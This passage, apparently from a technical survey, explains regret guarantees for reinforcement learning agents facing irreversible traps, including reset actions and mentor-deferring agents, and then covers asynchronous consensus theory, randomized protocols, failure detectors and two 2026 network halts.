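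Leike reports a theorem by Orseau that no Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The agent eventually expects to lose more than it gains by exploring further, which Orseau calls the "good enough effect". A co-author of the curiosity paper recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous, but he never tested it, and a Bayesian agent with sensible beliefs wouldn't have either.

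The agent's safety now depends on its prior, which can also make it far too cautious. Leike constructs a "dogmatic prior" for any computable routine. Such a prior might put 90 per cent of its weight on environments in which any departure from the routine leads to hell. Departing is then worth at most 0.1, so the agent sticks to the routine as long as it expects more than 0.1 from it, even if something far better is available. It never discovers its error, because an agent that follows the routine makes the same observations whether or not the hell exists. Early experimenters with electricity and chemicals could not have proved from the physics of their time that their experiments were harmless, so with a sufficiently dogmatic prior they would not have run them.

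Thompson sampling is a compromise that works well when there are no traps. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. Leike proves that its expected shortfall goes to zero in any countable class of environments. The same sampling that gives this guarantee also makes the agent eventually press the button. If it gives A a probability of 5 per cent, it has a 5 per cent chance of picking A and pressing in each round. It learns nothing from rounds without a press, so its beliefs stay the same, and the chance that it has still not pressed after a hundred rounds is about 0.6 per cent.

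### Learnable and unlearnable priors

One can require success on average, weighted by a prior, instead of success in every environment. A prior is learnable if some way of acting brings the expected regret per step to zero as the agent becomes more and more farsighted. This regret is measured from the beginning, so falling into a trap now adds to it.

A prior that includes traps is generally unlearnable. If A has a 5 per cent probability, an agent that never presses the button loses 1/2 per step in A and nothing in B, so its expected regret is 0.025 per step. Pressing at once gives an expected regret of 0.475 per step, and no other policy does better than never pressing. The regret of 0.025 remains however patient the agent is. The original Heaven or Hell problem is also unlearnable unless the prior assigns probability 1 to one of the environments. If the odds are 90 to 10, the best agent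 has an expected regret of 0.1 per step.

Some priors with traps are still learnable. Suppose a sign next to the button accurately describes what the button does, and reading it takes one step. An agent that reads the sign first loses at most one unit of reward and then acts perfectly, so its regret per step goes to zero, even though the button is still as deadly in B. In general, a prior with traps is learnable if the agent can learn enough about the irreversible steps before it has to take them, using a method it knows is safe. People often do this, for example when they test a rope with a small weight before trusting their lives to it.

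If a prior is unlearnable, the natural aim is to be Bayes-optimal, meaning to do as well on average as the prior allows. This is easy with one button and two environments. With many states and many possible environments, the agent has to weigh each action's immediate risk, what the action might reveal, and how that would change every later decision. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and computer scientists generally expect that no algorithm can solve all cases of one in a reasonable time. Even deciding whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard, so an agent may be unable to work out whether a safe way of learning exists.

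## What restores a guarantee when mistakes are irreversible

No agent can guarantee sublinear regret in Heaven or Hell, so any such guarantee needs an assumption that excludes the problem. Plaut and colleagues sort researchers' assumptions into three groups: the agent can make up for any mistake, it knows enough in advance to avoid the fatal ones, or it can ask for help.

### Environments with a way back

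The most common assumption is that the agent can recover from every mistake, for example because the environment is communicating. The time recovery takes then matters. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure it by the diameter *D*, which is the largest average number of steps needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair. If a walker in a ditch climbs out with probability 1/1,000 per step, the diameter is at least 1,000, and if the walker can go through a door but never return, it is infinite.

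Their algorithm, UCRL2, is deliberately optimistic. It considers all environments that are statistically compatible with its observations, picks the one that promises the highest average reward, and follows a nearly optimal policy for that one. It picks again once it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state. If the optimistic guess is right, the agent does about as well as possible. If it is wrong, the observations eventually contradict it, and the agent needs at most about *D* steps to get back from wherever the guess has led. The bound that Leike quotes comes from this work. For *S* states and *A* actions per state, Jaksch and colleagues prove in full that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after *T* steps is at most

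34 × *D* × *S* × √(*A* × *T* × log(*T*/δ)).

With 10 states, 2 actions, a diameter of 10 and δ = 0.05, this bound falls below 0.1 per step only after about 65 billion steps. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least 0.015 × √(*D* × *S* × *A* × *T*) in some environment, so a long way back raises worst-case regret for any learner. According to *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024), a later algorithm by Zhang and Ji achieves the best possible growth in worst-case regret but is impractical to compute.

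The same optimism is ruinous when mistakes cannot be undone. In the example of the button that leads to either heaven or hell, UCRL2 presses the button as soon as it learns that staying put gives a reward of only 1/2, because its observations have not ruled out heaven.

But not every irreversible step does harm. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of mixing cream into coffee. Dai calls an environment recoverable if the best achievable long-run average reward is the same from every state. Every communicating environment is recoverable, but a recoverable environment may also contain irreversible steps, as long as they leave the best achievable average unchanged.

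### Resets that count

Returning the agent to the start also makes mistakes repairable. Many regret bounds rely on an automatic reset after a fixed number of steps, so a walker who falls into the pit loses only the reward for the rest of that episode. This is reasonable in a simulation, where a reset takes almost no effort, but a robot that has fallen off a table needs a person to pick it up and perhaps replace a part.

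Dai therefore makes the reset an action the agent must choose. It always returns the agent to the initial state and gives no reward, and Dai counts how often the agent uses it. If every state is reachable from the initial state, adding this action makes the environment communicating, since the agent can get from any state to any other by resetting first. UCRL2 then works without changes, but it wastes resets because it starts with no information about what a reset does and estimates its value as optimistically as that of any other untried action. Dai's version, Reset-UCRL, has the reset's destination and zero reward built in.

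In Dai's numerical experiment, Reset-UCRL earned more reward than two versions of UCRL2 and used fewer resets. It never reset while it was in the best part of the environment, although it had no prior information about which part that was. The evidence is thin, since Dai shows typical runs in a single environment and proves no bound on the number of resets. Dai also assumes that the best policy from the initial state needs no resets, because the finished controller must work without them.

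### Knowing what is safe

If resets are impractical, the agent can start with knowledge of what is safe. In some work, it knows exactly which actions cause a catastrophe and only has to learn to do well with the others. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes two methods that require less knowledge. In both, the agent doesn't know the safety constraint at first but knows one policy that satisfies it by a margin.

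The spare room allows the agent to explore. Suppose a delivery robot is allowed to crash on at most 5 per cent of its trips, and its usual route leads to a crash on 1 per cent. It can try an unknown route on 4 per cent of trips, and even if all of those end in a crash, the total stays just below 5 per cent. But the robot may crash while exploring, so this kind of exploration is useful only if somebody puts it back on the road. Both methods assume that the agent is reset periodically and observes the safety costs.

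Other researchers give the agent a detailed prior over possible environments and let it avoid any action that is risky in at least one of them. Dai considers this too conservative for an agent that is supposed to adapt, and thinks it suits only truly irrecoverable errors. Dai also objects that the approach contradicts the premise of learning that the agent starts out ignorant.

### An advisor who never errs fatally

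In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) in effect replies to the second complaint. People already have the knowledge needed for any task they can do, so its existence is a modest assumption. Giving it to the agent is difficult, because much of it is intuitive and hard to formalise. Kosoy therefore lets the agent delegate any single action to an advisor and watch what the advisor does.

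The advisor must meet two conditions in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that lowers the reward achievable in the long run.
- The advisor takes an optimal action with a probability above some fixed ε.

An advisor who picks at random among the safe actions can meet both conditions and still perform badly, so delegating everything would not give the agent low regret.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing an environment and how the advisor would behave in it. It chooses which one to act on by Thompson sampling. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis it has not discarded gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the agent acts, and if not, it delegates to the advisor. As long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, the agent therefore takes only actions that the real advisor might take, which are safe.

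Delegating also gives the agent information. The agent delegates when the hypothesis it is following implies that the advisor takes the action more than a fraction ε of the time, while another hypothesis implies that the advisor never takes it, so watching the advisor helps to decide between them. In the button example, suppose the advisor would press with probability 10 per cent at each opportunity if the button led to bliss, and never if it led to nothing. A walker who starts with even odds and sees the advisor decline fifty times gives bliss a probability of only about half a per cent, without anyone having pressed the button.

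Kosoy proves that, for a planning horizon of *h* steps, regret grows at most like *h*^(3/4) and the number of delegations at most like *h*^(1/4). A horizon sixteen times as long therefore halves the bound on regret per step and doubles the bound on delegations. Regret is measured against the optimal policy, so the agent can end up far better than its advisor. The result requires finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and an agent tuned to its horizon in advance. The regret bound also grows roughly like the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2, so having a hundred times as many hypotheses makes the bound about a thousand times as large.

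Others have described the method as more limited than it is. The agent generalises through its hypotheses, so it needs enough confidence that the advisor *could* take an action, but it doesn't need to have seen the advisor take it in that exact state. Cohen and colleagues write that it does. Kosoy answers a question suggesting the same restriction in the comments on an online post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*. The theorem in Kosoy's paper states the regret bound in terms of hypotheses and actions, but Plaut and colleagues report that the bound grows in proportion to the number of states.

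### Mentors in general environments

Cohen and colleagues show that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. They also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and works in any computable environment. Mentee has beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy, and it estimates how much it would learn by handing over control for various numbers of steps. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. When it doesn't defer, it maximises expected reward.

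Cohen and colleagues prove that if Mentee's planning horizon stays bounded, then with probability one its chance of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, because its prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain. Under the same assumption, they prove that Mentee does at least as well in the limit as the mentor would from the same position.

Mentee's test environment was a 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, while a trap gave −30 per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, and otherwise moved at random. Mentee's average reward over 20 runs was higher than the mentor's and higher than that of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7 per cent of steps.

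Like asymptotic optimality, the guarantee of matching the mentor still holds if Mentee falls into a trap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe. When it acts on its own beliefs, it may generalise badly and destroy itself.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses this gap by making the agent pessimistic. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that rewards as low as −*L* are possible. Suppose it gets 0.9 per step and considers a scheme that might yield 1 per step forever or −*L* per step forever. If *L* is 99, the agent prefers the scheme only if it puts the risk below 1 in 1,000. If it believed rewards could not fall below 0, it would accept a risk of almost 1 in 10. Whenever the agent's expected value drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random, with probability *t*^(−1/3)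 at step *t*.

The agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor on only about *T*^(2/3) of the first *T* steps, ignoring smaller factors. This is again judged from the agent's own position, but a second theorem covers events that a short program can recognise. The agent's own choices never cause such an event unless a mentor has already caused it. The agent therefore avoids simple kinds of disaster that safe mentors would avoid. However, the random handovers alone take up a lot of the mentors' time. With a discount factor of 0.9, mentors still make about a fifth of the decisions around step one million, and about 3 per cent around step one billion.

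### Situations that never repeat

A driver never meets exactly the same traffic twice, so an agent that learns from a mentor also has to judge which situations are alike. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study this for an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far, and the overall chance of survival is the product of these payoffs. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per round leaves a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The *total* added risk, not just the *average* regret, therefore has to go to zero as the planned number of rounds grows.

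They assume what they call local generalization. Let μ(*s*, *a*) be the payoff of action *a* in situation *s*, and let *m*(*s*) be the mentor's action there. For some constant *L* and all situations *s* and *s*′,

|μ(*s*, *m*(*s*)) − μ(*s*, *m*(*s*′))| ≤ *L* × distance between *s* and *s*′.

Taking the action the mentor would take in a similar situation is nearly as safe as taking the action the mentor would take in the current one.

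This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing fraction of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Suppose situations are spread evenly along a line of length 1, which is divided into 10,000 equal stretches. In each stretch the mentor always goes left or always goes right, with no pattern across stretches. An agent that faces a million situations and asks 1,000 times learns the answer in at most a tenth of the stretches. It has to guess in the rest, and about 450,000 of its guesses are wrong. With *L* = 1, local generalization allows each wrong guess to carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is around 1 in 77,000.

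The mentor's policy must therefore have a pattern the agent can learn. If an adversary chooses every situation, it is enough that the policy belongs to a known class for which some learner makes only a limited number of wrong predictions. The rule "brake if the obstacle is closer than some unknown distance" does not meet this condition, because the adversary can keep placing obstacles where the learner is still unsure. But the rule is learnable if the adversary can choose only how likely each situation is and cannot concentrate the probability too much on a small set of situations. In either case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and rate of asking both go to zero.

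### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that must also earn reward. There may be infinitely many states, some mistakes may be irreversible, and nobody resets the agent. Regret compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently, so an agent that gets permanently stuck with no reward while the mentor goes on earning the maximum has regret of almost *T*. Local generalization now applies to the probabilities of the next state. The proof has three stages, each reducing a harder problem to an easier one.

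1. *Learning from occasional answers.* Start with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's action well if it sees the right answer every time. Ask in only about *k* of the *T* steps, chosen at random, and train the algorithm on those. The number of wrong predictions rises by a factor of at most about *T*/*k*.
2. *Asking when a situation is unfamiliar.* Before following a prediction, look for an earlier unfamiliar situation, within a distance *w* of the present one, in which the mentor took the predicted action. If there is none, ask. A wrong prediction then adds at most *L* × *w* to the risk.
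3. *From safety to reward.* The algorithm never observes payoffs, so its safety guarantee holds for all payoffs that satisfy local generalization, including ones that encode the chance of moving into a particular set of states. The agent's chances of being in any such set therefore stay close to the mentor's. If the total regret in stage 2 is *r*, the regret in reward is at most (*T* + 1) × *r*.

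If situations have *n* dimensions, Plaut and colleagues choose *w* = *T*^(−1/(*n*+1)) and *k* = *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes *T*/*k* = *T*^(1/(2*n*+2)) wrong predictions, each of which adds a risk of about *w*. Multiplying the two gives *r* = *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)), which goes to zero. The third stage multiplies this by *T*, so regret in reward grows at most like *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). The number of requests for help grows at the same rate, because covering an *n*-dimensional space with neighbourhoods of size *w* takes only about *T*^(*n*/(*n*+1)) further requests. Both are sublinear, so the agent does nearly as well as the mentor per step and asks for help less often over time.

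### The price of dimension

The bound on average regret falls like *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)), so halving it takes 2^(2*n*+2) times as many steps.

| Dimensions | Regret grows at most like | Steps needed to halve the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *T*^(3/4) | 16 times as many |
| 2 | *T*^(5/6) | 64 times as many |
| 5 | *T*^(11/12) | 4,096 times as many |
| 10 | *T*^(21/22) | about 4.2 million times as many |

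Ten numbers are very few for describing a traffic scene or a patient, so the theorem shows that such learning is possible in principle but gives little indication of how long it would take in practice. Irreversibility probably doesn't cause the exponent. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same one in 2012 for infinite environments where every mistake is recoverable. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of examples at the start, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking.

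### Mentors who err, know less or are absent

Both papers by Plaut and colleagues allow for mentor mistakes, but they guarantee only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor causes a catastrophe in one run out of a hundred, the agent may do so about as often. Kosoy's theorem assumes that the advisor never makes a fatal error, though in the online discussion Kosoy mentions an extension in which the advisor may lose long-term value with a small probability.

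A mentor may also know less than the agent. An agent that imitates its mentor, as in the 2025 paper, is not guaranteed ever to do better than the mentor. Kosoy's agent can surpass its advisor, but only through actions that the advisor sometimes takes. If the best plan begins with a step that no person would think of, the second condition on the advisor fails. Kosoy suggests requiring only that the advisor sometimes take a "good enough" action, and comparing the agent with the best policy that uses only such actions. This weaker requirement seems sensible, though it gives up the claim to optimality.

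However, the mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger. Cohen and colleagues believe that in complex environments people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because these are complicated and unfamiliar, and would not notice the danger if an agent proposed one. They therefore rely on a mentor who takes over, though they agree that one who could block each dangerous action as it came up would be better.

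If no mentor is available, the agent may be able to decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw, 2025) studies an agent that, for each input, either abstains, for a reward of 0, or carries out a ready-made policy, whose reward has an upper limit but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent picks a trusted region of inputs and acts there unless the evidence already shows that acting is harmful. Liaw proves sublinear regret if similar inputs give similar rewards and the inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The approach suits a program that reads X-rays and can leave a case alone, but not a car at full speed, for which doing nothing is also dangerous.

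The hardest objection is that situations that look similar can carry very different risks. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray look almost the same, but the risk of cancer might jump at exactly 3 mm. Plaut and colleagues answer that in this case the two spots are not similar, and a better description of the situation would place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know that description or the constant *L*, only how far the present situation is from certain earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues also prove that avoiding catastrophe is impossible without local generalization, even with a learnable mentor and well-behaved inputs.

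With this answer the theorem still holds, but all the difficulty now lies in measuring the distances. Plaut and colleagues concede that their algorithm needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and that building one is a major open problem. If the detector mistakes a new situation for a familiar one, the agent acts without asking, and the theorem's limit on the damage no longer applies.

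## Reaching agreement when an adversary controls timing

A scheduler can choose each step after seeing everything that has happened so far. Real networks are rarely so hostile, but a protocol that works against this scheduler works under any timing. The best-known result in this setting concerns consensus, in which several processes have to agree on one value. For example, when a bank transfer changes records on several computers, either all of them must make the change or none may.

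### The consensus problem

Each of *n* processes starts with an input of 0 or 1 and can make one irrevocable decision for 0 or 1. Aspnes (2018), in *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, lists three requirements:

- *Agreement*: all processes that decide choose the same value.
- *Validity*: that value is the input of some process.
- *Termination*: every process that does not crash eventually decides.

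Agreement and validity are safety properties, and termination is a liveness property. Any two of the three are easy to satisfy. Processes that always decide on 0 satisfy agreement and termination, processes that decide on their own inputs satisfy validity and termination, and processes that never decide satisfy agreement and validity.

If no process can crash, all three are easy too. Every process sends its input to all the others, waits until it has all *n* inputs, and picks the majority value, or 0 in a tie. But if one process may crash, the others could wait for its input forever. If they wait for only *n* − 1 inputs, they may disagree. With inputs 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, a process that misses a 0 picks 1, while a process that misses a 1 finds a tie and picks 0.

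Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic protocol that satisfies agreement and validity can guarantee that even one process ever decides in an asynchronous system. In their system, there is no limit on how long a message takes or how slowly a process runs. Processes also have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot tell a crashed process from a slow one. The result holds even when the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, at most one process crashes, and a crashed process simply stops.

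### How the scheduler keeps the outcome open

The proof assumes that some protocol meets all three requirements and then constructs a run in which no process decides. A configuration consists of the internal states of all processes and the messages still in transit. It is open if the processes could still decide either 0 or 1, depending on the scheduler, and settled if only one decision remains possible.

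The first step is to find an open starting configuration. With three processes, consider the inputs 000, 001, 011 and 111. By validity, 000 leads to 0 and 111 leads to 1. If none of the four configurations were open, two neighbours in this list would lead to different values, although they differ in only one process's input. If that process crashed before doing anything, the others would still have to decide, and because they would never learn its input, they would decide the same value from both configurations. This is a contradiction, so at least one of the four is open.

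The second step shows that the scheduler can deliver any waiting message and still keep the outcome open, possibly by delivering some other messages first. Suppose this fails for a message *m* to process *p*, so that delivering *m* always settles the outcome. Both outcomes are still possible, so delivering *m* settles the outcome as 0 in some configurations and as 1 in others. There must then be a configuration X and a step *s* leading from X to a configuration Y, such that delivering *m* settles the outcome as 0 in X and as 1 in Y (or the other way round). There are two cases.

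- If a process other than *p* takes step *s*, the order of *s* and the delivery of *m* makes no difference. Both orders lead to the same configuration, which would have to be settled on 0 and on 1.
- If *p* itself takes step *s*, let *p* pause in X. The others cannot tell whether it has crashed, so they must eventually decide without it. If they decide 0, *p* now wakes up, takes step *s* and receives *m*. This leads to the same configuration as if *p* had moved before the others, so it is settled on 1, although somebody has already decided 0. If they decide 1, *p* receives *m* without taking *s* first, which leads to the same contradiction with the values swapped.

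The scheduler can now keep the processes in a queue. In each stage, it delivers the first process's oldest message in a way that keeps the outcome open, then moves that process to the back. It can repeat this forever without any process ever deciding.

In this run, no process crashes, and every process takes infinitely many steps and receives every message sent to it. The possibility of a crash is enough to allow such a run, because the processes must be able to decide without any one of them. Assuming that every message eventually arrives therefore does not guarantee termination. Strong fairness for each delivery would not help either, because a message in transit stays deliverable until it arrives, which makes strong fairness equivalent to weak fairness here.

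The theorem does not establish how likely such a run is, and the scheduler has to time its deliveries very precisely to produce one. Fischer and colleagues stress that the problem may still be solvable in practice, under realistic timing assumptions or a weaker termination requirement. They also give a deterministic protocol that works if a majority of processes are alive at the start and none crashes later, so the difficulty comes from crashes during execution. The theorem implies that every asynchronous transaction commit protocol has a period in which one slow process can hold up all the others indefinitely.

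Bushkov and Guerraoui's *Safety-Liveness Exclusion in Distributed Computing* proves that, when processes communicate through shared memory, there is in general no strongest liveness property achievable together with agreement and validity. A strongest one does exist within a restricted family of properties, but it is weak, because it guarantees a decision only to a process that runs alone for long enough.

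### Private coins

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, lets the processes toss coins. With five processes, of which up to two may crash, each process repeats these steps:

1. Send your current preference to everyone and wait for three votes.
2. If all three are for the same value, send everyone an endorsement of that value. Otherwise send a blank message. Wait for three of these second messages.
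3. If at least one of them endorses a value, adopt it as your preference. If all three do, decide on it. If all three are blank, toss a coin to choose your next preference.

Five voters cannot cast three votes for 0 and three for 1, so all endorsements in a round are for the same value. Each process misses at most two of the five second messages, so if one process receives three endorsements, every other process receives at least one. Everyone then votes for that value in the next round and decides on it. This argument does not depend on the coins, so agreement holds however they land.

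The processes decide with probability one because in each round the coin tosses have some chance of bringing all preferences into line, and this chance does not shrink over time. This depends on the scheduler being unable to predict future tosses, though it may know everything else, including past tosses and the contents of messages. Aspnes notes that the proof for such a scheduler is much harder than for one that cannot read messages. Aguilera and Toueg (2012) published a proof for the stronger scheduler in *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm*, almost thirty years after the protocol appeared.

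A majority of the processes must also keep working. Otherwise the scheduler could delay all messages between two halves of the network, and each half would have to decide without the other.

Runs without a decision still exist, but together they have probability zero. If there were no such runs, replacing the coin tosses with a fixed list of outcomes would give a deterministic protocol that always terminates, which the theorem rules out. Agreement and validity could not be weakened in the same way without allowing errors, because any violation happens after finitely many tosses and therefore has a positive probability.

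Termination can take a very long time. Suppose, as a simplification, that all *n* processes toss a coin in every round and must all get the same side. Two of the 2^*n* possible results are unanimous, so the chance per round is 2^(1−*n*) and the average number of rounds is 2^(*n*−1). For five processes that is 16 rounds. For fifty it is about 5.6 × 10^14, which would take almost 18,000 years at a thousand rounds per second. The actual protocol does not always need a unanimous toss, but Ben-Or acknowledges that the expected number of rounds may be exponential. It stays constant if the number of faulty processes is at most about the square root of *n*, since independent tosses often give one side a lead of roughly that size.

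### A coin that everyone shares

With a shared coin, all processes that toss in the same round get the same result. If some other processes have adopted an endorsed value, the coin matches it with probability 1/2, provided that value doesn't depend on the coin. The preferences therefore agree after about two rounds on average, regardless of the number of processes.

*Distributed Randomness from Approximate Agreement* (2022) adapts the proof of Fischer and colleagues to show that asynchronous processes with only private coins cannot create a perfect shared coin if one of them may crash. But an imperfect coin is enough. If each side has at least a one-in-four chance of being the result that everyone sees, the preferences agree after at most four rounds on average. For processes with shared memory, Aspnes describes taking the majority of many private tosses. The scheduler can hide unfavorable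 tosses by stopping processes that are about to report them, but it can hide at most *n* − 1, which rarely changes the majority if the total number of tosses is large enough.

When the coin is revealed also matters. *Subcubic Coin Tossing in Asynchrony without PKI* (2026) defines a common coin as a random value that the adversary cannot predict. Suppose, for example, that the five processes above share a coin that becomes visible as soon as any process asks for it. Three fast processes have voted 0, 0 and 1, received only blank messages, and are about to use the coin. Two slow processes are still finishing the previous round, in which some messages were blank and some endorsed a value different from that round's coin. The scheduler can therefore steer each slow process to either value by choosing which messages reach it first.

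The scheduler now reads the new coin. If the coin shows 0, the scheduler steers both slow processes to 1, which makes three votes for 1. If it shows 1, the scheduler steers them to 0, which gives 0 a majority. Either way, it can let one slow process receive three equal votes and endorse the value opposite the coin's. One process now has the coin's value, another has the opposite, and the scheduler can still steer the rest, so it can repeat this in every later round. Private coins resist this attack because one process's toss reveals nothing about the next one.

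A protocol with a shared coin must therefore reveal the coin only after fixing the value that the coin has to match. *Two More Algorithms for Randomized Signature-Free Asynchronous Binary Byzantine Consensus* (2020) defines a coin that stays hidden until at least *t* + 1 working processes have asked for it, where *t* is the maximum number of faulty processes. In the example, *t* is 2 and three processes are already asking, so the voting rules would have to change as well.

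### A network that delivers at random

The randomness can also come from the network. *Byzantine Consensus in the Random Asynchronous Model* (Danezis, Komatovic and colleagues, 2025) assumes that at each step the network picks a sender and a receiver at random and delivers the oldest message between them. Delays still have no upper limit, and some processes may misbehave arbitrarily. If fewer than a third of all processes misbehave, a deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement and validity in every run. It also terminates with probability one, because in each round the messages have some chance of arriving in an order that makes all working processes adopt the same value.

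This result requires that every pair with a message waiting has at least some fixed chance of being picked next, independently of earlier picks. In an earlier version of the model, the network picked individual messages at random, which let faulty processes regain control of the order by flooding the network with messages. Danezis and colleagues report that some consensus systems have run in production for long periods without a random coin and without losing liveness, which their model would explain. But a network that is under attack or has a persistent pattern of delays may not deliver messages at random. Aspnes makes a similar objection to random scheduling in general, and prefers to put the coins in the processes, where the designer controls them.

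### Delays that are eventually bounded

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, keep the protocol deterministic and assume something about timing instead. They consider two versions of partial synchrony:

- There is a limit Δ on message delays, but the processes don't know it.
- The processes know Δ, but it holds only from some unknown moment on, the global stabilization time.

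The unknown limit in the first version resembles the unknown bound *k* in finitary fairness. A designer cannot simply guess a limit and treat every slower process as faulty. If the guess is too low, all processes may soon count as faulty, and a consensus protocol guarantees nothing about the decisions of faulty processes.

For the second version, Dwork and colleagues show that a correct protocol must keep agreement and validity even if the network never stabilises. If the protocol violated either one in some run, the violation would occur at a definite moment, and the network could still stabilise after that. The same violation would then appear in a run that the model allows, so the protocol would not be correct. A network that never stabilises can therefore delay the decision forever but cannot cause a wrong one.

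Termination therefore depends on the assumption that the system eventually stabilises. The protocols decide within a known time after stabilisation, so the limit on delays only has to hold until then. Tolerating up to *t* crashed processes requires at least 2*t* + 1 processes in total, and tolerating up to *t* that behave arbitrarily requires at least 3*t* + 1. Unlike the theorem about random coins, this one limits the wait after stabilisation, but users do not know when stabilisation occurs.

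### Failure detectors

Because the trouble comes from not knowing whether a process has crashed, Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, ask how much information about crashes is enough. Each process has a failure detector, a component that lists the processes it currently suspects of having crashed. The detector may be wrong, and may add and remove the same working process infinitely often. It needs only two properties:

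- *Completeness*: from some time on, at least one working process permanently suspects each process that has crashed.
- *Accuracy*: there is some working process that, from some time on, no working process suspects.

By exchanging lists, the processes can make sure that *all* working processes eventually suspect every crashed one. Chandra and Toueg's protocol then has the processes take turns as coordinator. In each round:

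1. Every process sends the coordinator its current estimate and the number of the round in which it adopted it.
2. The coordinator waits for estimates from a majority, picks the most recently adopted one, and proposes it to everyone.
3. Each process waits until it either receives the proposal, which it adopts, or suspects the coordinator, in which case it refuses.
4. The coordinator waits for replies from a majority. If they are all acceptances, it announces the decision.

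Once a majority has adopted a value, every later coordinator hears from at least one member of that majority and can propose only that value, which secures agreement. Termination depends on the detector's two conditions. Completeness prevents processes from waiting forever for a crashed coordinator, and accuracy ensures that a working coordinator that nobody suspects eventually gets a turn, and its proposal succeeds. The protocol also needs a majority of processes to keep working. If the detector never meets its two conditions, the processes may never decide, but any decisions they do make will still agree.

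Most real detectors use timeouts. Each process regularly sends a message to show that it is alive, and others suspect it if they hear nothing for some time. If a suspected process turns out to be alive, the detector waits longer before suspecting it again. With a timeout that starts at one second and doubles after each mistake, a detector facing delays of up to 50 seconds makes at most six mistakes about a given process. If delays can keep growing, the detector may never stop making mistakes. No detector with both properties can exist in a fully asynchronous system, since it would contradict the theorem of Fischer and colleagues.

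The approach therefore still relies on timing, but it separates the information the protocol needs from how the system obtains it. Chandra and Toueg also cite a companion result that, when a majority of processes are working, any detector good enough for consensus provides at least as much information as these two properties describe. The conditions need to hold only long enough to reach a decision, although nobody can say in advance how long that is.

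### A deployed network that stopped

All these protocols stop making decisions if too many processes fail. This happened in March 2026 to the Open Audio Protocol, a network whose servers, called validators, agree on shared records for music streaming. Its consensus software, CometBFT, needs validators with more than two-thirds of the voting power to accept each new block of records. According to Open Audio Protocol's *Postmortem* (2026), the network produced no new blocks for 38 hours and 50 minutes, from the early morning of 24 March to the afternoon of 25 March. Users could still stream music and read existing data, but nobody could write new data.

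A cleanup routine at one operator had accidentally deleted data that its 17 validators needed for consensus. Another operator, with 20 validators, had changed its network addresses, which left most of them unreachable. The consensus software also counted 50 validators while the application's database listed only 45, which raised the number needed for a block to 34. If all 17 damaged validators were among the 50, their loss alone left at most 33. The operators consider this mismatch less important than the fact that many validators failed together because they shared an operator.

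The growing timeouts then slowed the recovery. CometBFT gives slow validators more time after each failed round, much as a failure detector waits longer after each mistake. On this network, a round took about 1 second at first and 0.225 seconds longer after every failure, so round 1,000 took more than three and a half minutes. By the operators' formula, the first 1,000 rounds take about 31.5 hours. A validator that restarted went back to round 0 and had to catch up on every round it had missed. To end the halt, the team corrected the database, worked with the operators to bring validators back, and released a patch that let timeouts grow more slowly.

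This halt occurred because the network had lost the two-thirds majority that its guarantee required, and no scheduler had to arrange messages to cause it. Progress resumed only after people restored the majority.

Software can also wait for something that will never happen. On 29 May 2026, the blockchain Sui stopped for almost six hours, the last of three halts in two days. Sui (2026) traces this halt to the procedure that sets up the network's shared source of randomness. The procedure failed because too few validators took part, and a bug kept the failure from being saved to disk. After restarting, the validators had no record of it, so they kept waiting for the result they needed to close the current operating period. The developers fixed the bug and added a way for validators to close a stuck period at an agreed point.

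## Learning against an opponent that reacts

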